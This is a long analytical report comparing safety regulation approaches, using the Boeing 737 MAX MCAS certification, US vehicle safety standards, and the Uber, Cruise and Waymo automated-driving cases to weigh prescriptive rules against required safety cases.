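The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how MCAS changed. At first it was meant for fast, tight turns. It acted only if the aircraft sensed both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. At those speeds it had to work without a high G-force, so one false angle reading could now set it off in ordinary flight.

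A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on both flights that crashed. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, it activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people aboard.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column.

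### The argument for a single sensor

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous" in the unusual manoeuvres it had designed the function for. For ordinary flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classed it as "major", a less severe category. Neither class was "catastrophic", so the ban on single failures didn't apply.

A hazardous failure may happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing reached this figure by multiplying two others. Boeing assumed a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The reviewers objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that manufacturers don't normally use it this way.

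The discount makes some sense for a function that acts only in rare manoeuvres. But the low-speed version could respond to a false reading in ordinary flight, where an airliner spends nearly all its time. If Boeing had classed that case as hazardous too, it would have lost the discount, and MCAS would have had to be 1,000 times as reliable. The hypothetical sensor that goes wrong once in 100,000 hours meets the hazardous limit only with the discount.

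The choice of class also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. In ten seconds it would move the full 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond in four seconds. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its test pilots responded in about that time, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the hazard classification, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough, but they kept it at "hazardous".

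An example shows why the engineer was right to ask. Suppose unwanted activation happens once in 10 million hours, the limit for hazardous failures, and one crew in ten reacts too slowly to recover. The aircraft then crashes once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. Boeing needed to know how many crews would react too slowly, but it had classified the failure based on a typical crew's reaction.

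The assumption about how quickly pilots respond came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it, and traced the three seconds allowed for acting back to at least 1968. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed time for noticing a fault only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had asked Boeing to defend the standard number it used in its safety argument.

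Other weaknesses came from how Boeing did the analysis. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the stall warning and the wrong speed and altitude displays that a false angle-of-attack reading also triggers. Boeing assumed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

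The latest safety analysis of the MCAS software that the reviewers found predated the low-speed change. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was still the critical case. The reviewers also got the impression that Boeing's hazard assessments described a finished design and had little influence on it, which was a problem with the Nimrod's safety case too.

### Questions that stayed inside the company

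Boeing engineers did ask about relevant ways MCAS could fail. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved MCAS he hadn't known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow reaction could be catastrophic.

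Boeing's engineers found the hazards, and the company failed to act on them. An outside reviewer could have helped most at this point, but no rule required Boeing to pass on its engineers' doubts. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that anyone gave it to the FAA.

The prospect of scrutiny also affected how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees worried that presenting it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which the 737 already had. These employees made the regulator's questions less likely instead of preparing for them by looking for weaknesses.

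Boeing denies hiding anything and told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the extended version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But the information was scattered among many documents and several groups of officials, and the certification documents left out key details, including which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing and the FAA set out difficult certification questions in documents called issue papers. They produced 88 for the 737 MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

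Pilots knew even less about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether he knew that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Their language about Boeing is harsh, but their technical account largely matches the international reviewers' account.

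### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Most aviation regulators let some of a manufacturer's own employees approve work on their behalf, because those employees know the aircraft best. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans (87%). The FAA at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

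The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one of these authorised employees. At least four of them wrote, approved or received the documents containing the ten-second result. But they worked for Boeing, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw signs that the company had put undue pressure on them. They were supposed to try to settle difficult questions inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

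Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That came to two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been properly involved, but there are reasons to doubt this. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The draft acknowledged gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but identified no "noncompliances". In February 2019, FAA engineers rejected Boeing's plan to remove some of the lightning protection from the wings of another airliner, the 787, and their managers overruled them a week later. A regulator needs engineers who can see why a design should be refused, and it also needs managers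 who will support the refusal.

### Would a rule have caught it?

Several existing rules could have blocked the design of MCAS, but whether they did depended on decisions about how to classify or test it. The ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the single sensor if Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as catastrophic. Another rule requires a test of how the aircraft handles after the stabiliser has moved the wrong way for three seconds. Boeing used the speed of the ordinary electric controls, 0.2 degrees a second, which moved the stabiliser 0.6 degrees, and the aircraft passed. At the speed of MCAS, the stabiliser would have moved 0.81 degrees in that time, and MCAS could keep moving it to 2.5 degrees. Under FAA guidance, a single failure must not set off a system that warns of a stall by pushing the nose down. The reviewers thought MCAS might count as such a system,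 but nobody had treated it as one.

The FAA could have left less room for error with a blunter rule, requiring any software that can move the stabiliser without a pilot's command to compare two sensors. An engineer could have checked compliance from a diagram, without assuming anything about how fast pilots react. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so compliance would have cost little. Sensors of this type were also known to be fragile. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases on American aircraft since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other causes had damaged them.

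But someone would have had to write the rule before Boeing designed MCAS, and no commercial airliner had used the stabiliser in quite this way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a broader rule, under which the FAA would require every function used in flight-critical tasks to tolerate faults, for example by comparing signals. Regulators could have written that rule without foreseeing MCAS, which makes it the best case for prescription here. Applying it would still require judgement about which functions are critical.

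One rule narrowed the search for hazards by requiring a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Boeing hadn't changed the angle sensors, so it didn't have to reassess them, even though a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule correctly.

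### What changed after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. They must also disclose any failure they have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. The first duty covers functions like MCAS, and the second would probably have required Boeing to disclose the ten-second result.

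The Act restricts delegation as well. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour before company employees may approve the safety assessment. This requirement is aimed at mistakes like the four-second assumption, but it will help only if the FAA has good evidence of how ordinary crews react. The Act also gives the FAA a say in which employees may act on its behalf and forbids managers from interfering with them. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

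The Act also prescribed equipment by barring the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. When two further versions of the 737 MAX missed the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that they had an additional check on the angle reading and a way to silence false stall warnings. Airlines must eventually add both to the 737 MAXs they already fly. Congress could order specific remedies once the fault was known.

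The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rules for these assessments, more than two decades after advisers recommended changes in 2001. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) reports that the revised rules took effect on 24 September 2024 for newly certified aircraft and standardised requirements that the FAA had previously imposed case by case. The text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, bans any single failure with catastrophic results, but the ban still depends on someone recognising that a failure would be catastrophic. Manufacturers must also eliminate significant hidden faults where practical, or at least limit how long they can stay hidden.

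Another 2024 rule gives aircraft manufacturers until 2027 to set up safety management systems, which adds a planning requirement to the existing mix. The FAA has also begun to delegate again. It had inspected each new 737 MAX itself before delivery since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of those final approvals, with the two alternating weeks. The approvals cover whether an individual aircraft matches the certified design, not whether the design is safe.

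It is too early to measure what the reforms have achieved. A major certification programme can take five years, so an airliner whose manufacturer applied in late 2024 might not enter service until about 2029. The FAA could produce useful evidence sooner by publishing how often its own checks lead a manufacturer to change an assumption about pilots.

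## Cars: technical standards, self-certification and automated driving

An American carmaker, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, can sell a new model without first getting government approval for its design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them, a system called self-certification. NHTSA can intervene later if it finds a violation or a defect.

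Carmakers do not have to argue that the car as a whole is safe. Some standards nearly prescribe a part. For example, side doors must withstand a crushing test, which carmakers pass by putting a beam inside the door. Other standards set a result, such as a limit on the injury measured on a dummy in a side impact. A laboratory can determine whether a car meets either kind of standard.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That figure overstates their effect, but even a much smaller one would be better evidence than exists for any safety case regime.

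### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

The estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) draw on 82 evaluations that NHTSA had published since 1975. A typical evaluation compares the crash records of cars of the same model built just before and just after the model received a piece of equipment.

Kahane then combined the results. His example starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by 25.3%, to 381, so together the three save 619 drivers. The model runs this calculation in reverse, starting from real deaths, so 381 belted drivers killed in modern cars imply that another 619 would have died without the equipment.

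For 2012 the model gives these figures:

| Equipment | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 |
| Side-impact protection, including side air bags | 1,512 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 |
| Everything else | 3,925 |

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Its figure is low because only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it in 2012.

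The model's total is more reliable than its breakdown by technology. NHTSA's official estimate is that seat belts saved 12,174 lives in 2012, compared with a scenario in which people stopped wearing belts but kept all other safety equipment. Kahane's model gives a higher figure for belts because it removes all the equipment at once, which leaves more deaths for belts to have prevented. The model also starts from crashes that happened, so it would miss any extra risks drivers take because they feel protected.

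Vehicle equipment explains only part of the improvement in road safety. Deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that better vehicles and greater use of belts cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, while everything else, including better roads, better medicine and an older population of drivers, cut it to 43%. Multiplied together, these leave 19% of the original risk, which matches the 81% fall. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the standards by counting the whole decline.

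Seat belts save lives only when people wear them. The largest jump in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, came when states began requiring drivers and passengers to buckle belts that had been in their cars for years. These laws made the earlier requirement to install belts effective.

### How much credit the rules deserve

Carmakers fitted some of this equipment before regulators required it. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, attributed 552,174 of the 860,000 lives saved, or 64%, to the standards and the rest to voluntary fitting. They based this split on the share of new vehicles that already had the equipment just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If the share was 30%, they treated 30% as voluntary in every later year and credited the standard with the other 70%.

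That assumes voluntary fitting of stability control would have stopped growing when NHTSA proposed requiring it in September 2006, which seems unlikely in some cases. Between the 2004 and 2007 model years, the share of new light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) that had it rose from 16.8% to 49.4%. At that pace, every new light truck would have had it by about 2012, when the requirement took full effect. The share of ordinary cars rose only from 12.5% to 20.2%, a pace that would not have reached 100% until the late 2030s. So the rule may have added little for light trucks and a great deal for cars. These straight-line projections are crude, and some carmakers may have fitted stability control early because they expected the rule.

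Simons and colleagues also mention an error in the other direction. They counted early equipment as if it met the later standard, and some of it may not have. Even if carmakers would eventually have saved half of the 552,174 lives without being told to, the standards would still have saved about 276,000. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safer Vehicles* estimates that seat belts and air bags alone prevented 425,000 deaths, again without separating out the deaths carmakers would have prevented anyway.

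The equipment was also cheap for what it achieved. It added about $2,400 to the price of an average new car in 2019. The national cost that year, including extra fuel, was $38 billion, or about $950,000 for each life saved, without counting the 1.9 million injuries prevented.

Carmakers respond to publicity as well as to law. IIHS, the insurers' research body, has crash-tested cars and published ratings since 1995. It estimates that changes made in response to its ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its tests go beyond the federal ones, and a carmaker may ignore them if it accepts a bad score. Neither the ratings nor the federal standards require carmakers to argue that their cars are safe.

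All these estimates compare cars that have the equipment with cars that don't. They don't show that requiring manufacturers to justify their designs would have worked less well, because no country tried that instead. Still, it is hard to see what a written argument from each manufacturer would have added to an order to fit seat belts. People sit in much the same position in every car and hit much the same surfaces in a crash, so the best remedy was nearly the same for every car, and NHTSA could count deaths to check whether it worked.

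### Why automated driving strains these rules

An automated car has no single part that NHTSA could require the way it required seat belts. Whether the car hits a pedestrian depends on what its sensors detect, how its software classifies the pedestrian and predicts their movement, and how the car responds. A software update can change any of these overnight. A laboratory can repeat a seat belt test exactly, but no one can exactly recreate the conditions on a city street at night. A developer who knows which scenes the regulator will test can also tune the software to pass them.

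Self-certification also requires a standard to certify against. The Volvo SUVs that Uber converted for automated driving met every federal standard before the conversion and still met them afterwards, because no standard covered the automated driving system.

Engineers have tried to fill the gap with voluntary standards. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in ordinary cars. The developer rates each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm. These ratings set a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. The developer must then compile a safety case arguing that the car's systems meet the resulting requirements.

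Suppose a fault could wrench the steering wheel at motorway speed. The fault rates D because it could kill people, cars spend a lot of time at that speed, and few drivers could correct it. If the developer decides that most drivers could correct it, the level drops to C. As with Boeing's four-second assumption, a judgement about human reactions determines how much work the engineers must do, and that judgement has to change completely in a car with no driver.

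ISO 26262 has a bigger gap for automated driving because it does not cover dangers that can arise when every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these, such as when a camera cannot make out a person against a low sun.

UL 4600, a standard published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without a human watching. The developer must write a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and software updates, and an independent assessor must check it. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles, but it has long lists of topics that the safety case must either address or justify leaving out. The developer must also choose measurements to track after launch that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case.

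The lists are a sensible way to catch missing hazards, because someone other than the developer wrote them. But developers could also come to treat them as forms to fill in. Sujan and colleagues found that some car makers already used their ISO 26262 safety cases mainly to store documents.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's converted Volvos killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was in the driver's seat to take over if needed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigators' report, reconstructs what the car did.

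The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but it was designed to delay braking for one second in case the alarm was false. Even after that delay it did not brake hard, because Uber allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

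The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of its risks as a contributing factor. They also noted that the pedestrian had taken methamphetamine and crossed where crossing was not allowed. An attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to react.

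Uber's testing unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no full-time safety manager and no formal safety plan. The people who worked there nevertheless knew about most of the weaknesses:

| Weakness | What the company knew or had decided | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software did not expect jaywalkers | Operators trained for them and met them on the road | Software can predict that a pedestrian will cross anywhere |
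| Operators might stop watching the road | Managers had caught 18 breaking the phone rule since April 2017 | A camera alerts the operator and a supervisor |
| Only one person in the car | Managers had removed the second in autumn 2017, partly to run more cars | Two people in each car |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Engineers had disabled it to avoid radar interference | Engineers changed the radar frequency and left the braking on |
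| One-second delay before emergency braking | Engineers had added it to avoid braking for false alarms | The car brakes at once, even if it can only soften the impact |

The first row is the most relevant to the claim under test. Uber taught its operators to look out for jaywalkers but built software that didn't allow for them. Anyone who had to write down how the car would deal with a person crossing mid-block would probably have noticed the contradiction. Boeing engineers at least raised the awkward question about a single sensor in an email, but Uber had no document that required anyone to compare what it taught operators with how it designed the software.

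No law required such a document. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 safety topics and encouraged developers to publish a self-assessment, but the agency had no process for judging the assessments. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona asked for no application from companies that kept a person in the car. It asked companies testing empty cars for a written statement but had no way to check whether the statement was true.

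After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads and commissioned an outside review in addition to its own. Before it resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, it made the changes in the table, set up a separate safety department and sent NHTSA a self-assessment. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the pedestrian. Uber could be expected to pass this test, since it had just studied the crash. But the reviewers' list suggests that the weaknesses were easy to find once someone looked for them.

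A death and the loss of permission to test in Arizona prompted that search, so the Tempe case is not proof that a legal duty would have prompted one earlier. A self-assessment with little detail might have covered all 12 topics without mentioning jaywalkers. The investigators complained that the reports NHTSA had received varied widely in detail.

A simple prescriptive rule against switching off a car's emergency braking without an equally good replacement might also have saved the woman. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, sent a standard Volvo of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly before impact. Uber broke no rule by disabling the emergency braking, because the federal standards did not require it.

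The investigators nevertheless wanted NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to judge whether each plan contained adequate safeguards, including a way to check that operators were paying attention. They asked Arizona to require an application explaining how the company would manage the risk of crashes and inattention, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. They reasoned that a regulator had to look at the whole plan because nobody yet had a good measure of how well software perceives a street.

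NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) listed recommendations on automated vehicles that NHTSA and others had yet to act on. NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber finish building a safety management system in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's automated-driving unit. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, many states still had no safety requirements that developers must meet before testing.

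### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

California did require permits, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had them. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission let Cruise sell rides in driverless cars across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

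Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to stay put after some kinds of collision and move out of traffic after others, and the error triggered the wrong response.

Pulling over is normally safe. Rules for driverless cars commonly require them to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong, and a car parked at the kerb seems to meet that better than one blocking a lane. San Francisco's fire department had also complained for months about driverless cars that stopped in the way of fire engines. No investigator blamed those complaints for the design, but they gave any company a reason to want its cars out of the road. A safety argument that treated the kerb as the safe place would also have needed to consider the possibility that someone was under the car.

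The Intercept reported in November 2023 that Cruise's internal safety materials had recorded other hazards. They raised doubts about how its cars would behave around children and whether the cars would detect large holes in the road. Cruise replied that the risk to children was very low. If the report is right, Cruise's safety staff were finding hazards, and the company kept its cars on the road while it worked on them. Earlier that year, Cruise had also published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, but those figures could not have shown the risk of a rare sequence such as this one.

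California's regulators relied heavily on Cruise's own account of its testing when they granted the permits, and they did not catch the flaw. The day after the crash, Cruise staff played officials a video of it but did not mention the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen that part of the video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and that poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

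The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the missing information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and it also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

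If a company will not volunteer what a video shows, a regulator should not expect it to volunteer the weak points of its safety case. A blunt rule might have worked better here, as it might have with Boeing's sensor. After any contact with a person or an unidentified object, the car would have to stay put until a human had looked. This would block some streets after trivial bumps, but it would not depend on the software classifying the collision correctly.

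### Where the law now asks for justification

Governments have mostly responded to automated driving by asking for arguments, and usually for fixed tests as well.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows a car to drive itself only if the government has authorised it, and a named company must answer for how it drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes drunk and tired drivers. The Law Commissions, official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but Parliament left the contents of an application to later regulations. The Act does make it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information that matters to safety, which is directly relevant to the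 Cruise case. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and introduce the full system in the second half of 2027, so researchers cannot yet study authorisations under the full system.

In 2020, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries adopted Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. An approval authority runs prescribed tests and audits the manufacturer's written account of the system's hazards and how the manufacturer has dealt with them. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of cars in use.

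The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark, which is one per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives the American rate for 2025 as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million, so the benchmark is about three times as strict at that speed. A thousand cars driving 12 hours a day would need more than two years to cover 10 million hours, so the manufacturer, as with aircraft, has to argue that it will meet the figure.

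California has required permits for testing automated cars since 2014. In April 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies also submit a safety case. At the federal level, NHTSA proposed AV STEP in January 2025, a programme in which independent assessors would check a company's safety case and safety management. Joining would be voluntary, so the programme would not cover companies with little to show the assessors, such as Uber in 2018. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in 2026, would make a safety case compulsory.

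### Crash rates and published safety cases

Some developers wrote safety cases before any American law required them. Aurora, which builds driverless lorries and had bought Uber's testing unit, published the outline of its case in 2021. Its main claims include proficient driving when everything works and safe behaviour when something fails. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Both documents explain how the company organises its argument, so outsiders can judge the structure. Neither contains all the evidence, however, so outsiders can't look for test results that contradict the argument.

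Waymo's crash record is very good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Claims reflect blame as well as harm, because insurers pay them only when someone holds the car's owner responsible, but they don't depend on how anyone reports crashes to the government.

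Deaths are still too rare to compare reliably with the rate for human drivers. At the national average, human drivers would have had about 0.6 fatal outcomes in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average.

None of these results shows that the safety case made Waymo's cars safer, because the company also has excellent sensors, more driving data than its rivals and a long history of expanding slowly. Cruise described a similar safety programme and had a very different outcome. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Stopping for a school bus is a basic rule of American traffic law, and a fixed test using a parked bus with flashing lights and a folding stop sign would check for it in an afternoon.

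Comparing states won't show whether requiring a safety case improves safety either. If California requires one and its neighbours don't, a company will probably still run much the same software in all of them. Waymo and Aurora could provide better evidence. They presumably sometimes hold back a software release because the safety case doesn't support it. They could run the rejected and corrected versions through the same simulated streets and publish the difference in collisions.

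## When prescribing technical fixes works better

A parked school bus is a good test for a driverless car because every car should respond the same way and an inspector can see whether the car stopped. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses similar considerations to predict which type of rule will work in which industry.

### Matching the rule to the industry

Management-based rules govern how a company plans, prescriptive rules govern what it does, and performance-based rules govern the results. Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of the three would work if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, because officials could then write a perfect rule for every factory. In practice, the choice depends on what officials can find out cheaply.

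The framework's two factors are how alike companies are, both to one another and over time, and how cheaply the regulator can measure the harm they cause. If companies use similar equipment and seldom change it, officials need to find a good technical solution only once.

| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
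| **Harm costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat plants to analyse their own hazards, because the traditional inspections were missing bacteria and production methods were changing quickly. Inspectors had checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria.

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a company usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes. The wider this gap in knowledge, the more there is to gain from letting the company choose. But these gains may not materialize, because a company has no automatic reason to spend money on public safety or to reveal what it knows. A regulator that knows too little to write a rule may also know too little to judge the company's argument, which is one of Leveson's objections to safety cases. The gap is therefore a good reason to demand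 a justification only if the regulator can hire people able to evaluate it.

The framework doesn't fit all the evidence. It would suggest limiting or taxing toxic chemical releases, because factories that use these chemicals differ widely and report their releases by weight every year. Yet Bennear found that laws requiring only a plan seem to have reduced releases.

### Three more conditions

The company's own gain from safety probably explains the results at the chemical plants, since looking for ways to cut waste can pay for itself. Massachusetts required plants to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to follow it. That approach makes sense only if many of the planned changes pay for themselves. A fire wall on an oil platform doesn't pay for itself, so the regulator needs the power to order one or to refuse permission to operate without it.

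Prescribing technical fixes also works better when someone knows a fix that works and the technology changes slowly. The framework counts change over time as one of the ways companies can differ, but it should be considered separately, because a rule that suits every company in an industry when officials write it can suit none of them five years later.

| Condition | Seat belt | Old oil platform | New kind of software |
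|---|---|---|---|
| Are the sites or products alike? | Yes | No, layouts and equipment differ | No |
| Can the regulator measure the harm? | Yes, from crash tests and deaths | Leaks yes, disasters no | Often only after an accident |
| Who knows more about the risk? | Officials know enough | The operator | The developer, though it may not know much |
| Is there a known fix? | Yes | For some hazards, such as a broken riser | For a few familiar failures |
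| How fast does the technology change? | Slowly | Slowly | Fast |
| Does the company gain from safety? | Only if buyers pay for it | Partly, but a disaster is rare | It varies |
| Best approach | Prescribe | Prescribe the known fixes and require justification for the rest | Require justification, with fixed tests for familiar failures |

The last column needs the most care, because new software can fail in familiar ways. Boeing's MCAS and Cruise's driving software were both new, so the framework favors requiring justification, but a simple rule might have prevented the harm in each case. Regulators would therefore do better to choose an approach for each hazard than one for a whole industry.

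An ordered fix works better than a duty to justify only if enough sites are alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duty to justify removes a certain hazard at only 34% of sites, because companies at the other sites overlook it or fail to act. An ordered fix removes it at 90% of the sites whose layout it suits. The order then removes the hazard at more sites if it suits more than about 38% of them (0.34 ÷ 0.90). If skilled reviewers raise the duty's success rate to 51%, the order has to suit more than about 57%. The comparison favours the order in one respect, because it covers only one hazard and a safety case is supposed to cover them all.

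### What fixed rules do well

Checking fixed rules takes few resources, whereas judging arguments takes many experts. In the *NYTimes* discussion, Leveson pointed out that Norway had about 100 people with postgraduate or equivalent training auditing 105 offshore installations. At that ratio, the United States would need more than 3,300 auditors for its 3,500 installations, though many of them are small and wouldn't need as much attention.

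Companies also find it hard to argue their way around a fixed rule. Leveson gave an American example, the refrigerator latch, in testimony on offshore drilling that appears in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Children were climbing into abandoned refrigerators and suffocating because the doors latched from the outside. Manufacturers insisted they couldn't afford a safer latch. After Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act in 1956, manufacturers switched to magnetic latches, which a child can push open from inside and which turned out to be cheaper and more reliable.

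Under a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the manufacturers could have submitted their cost estimates and argued that a safer latch was not practicable. An official would then have had to prove them wrong about their own product. The example also shows that nobody needs to know the fix in advance if the result is easy to test, since officials only had to check that the door opened from inside.

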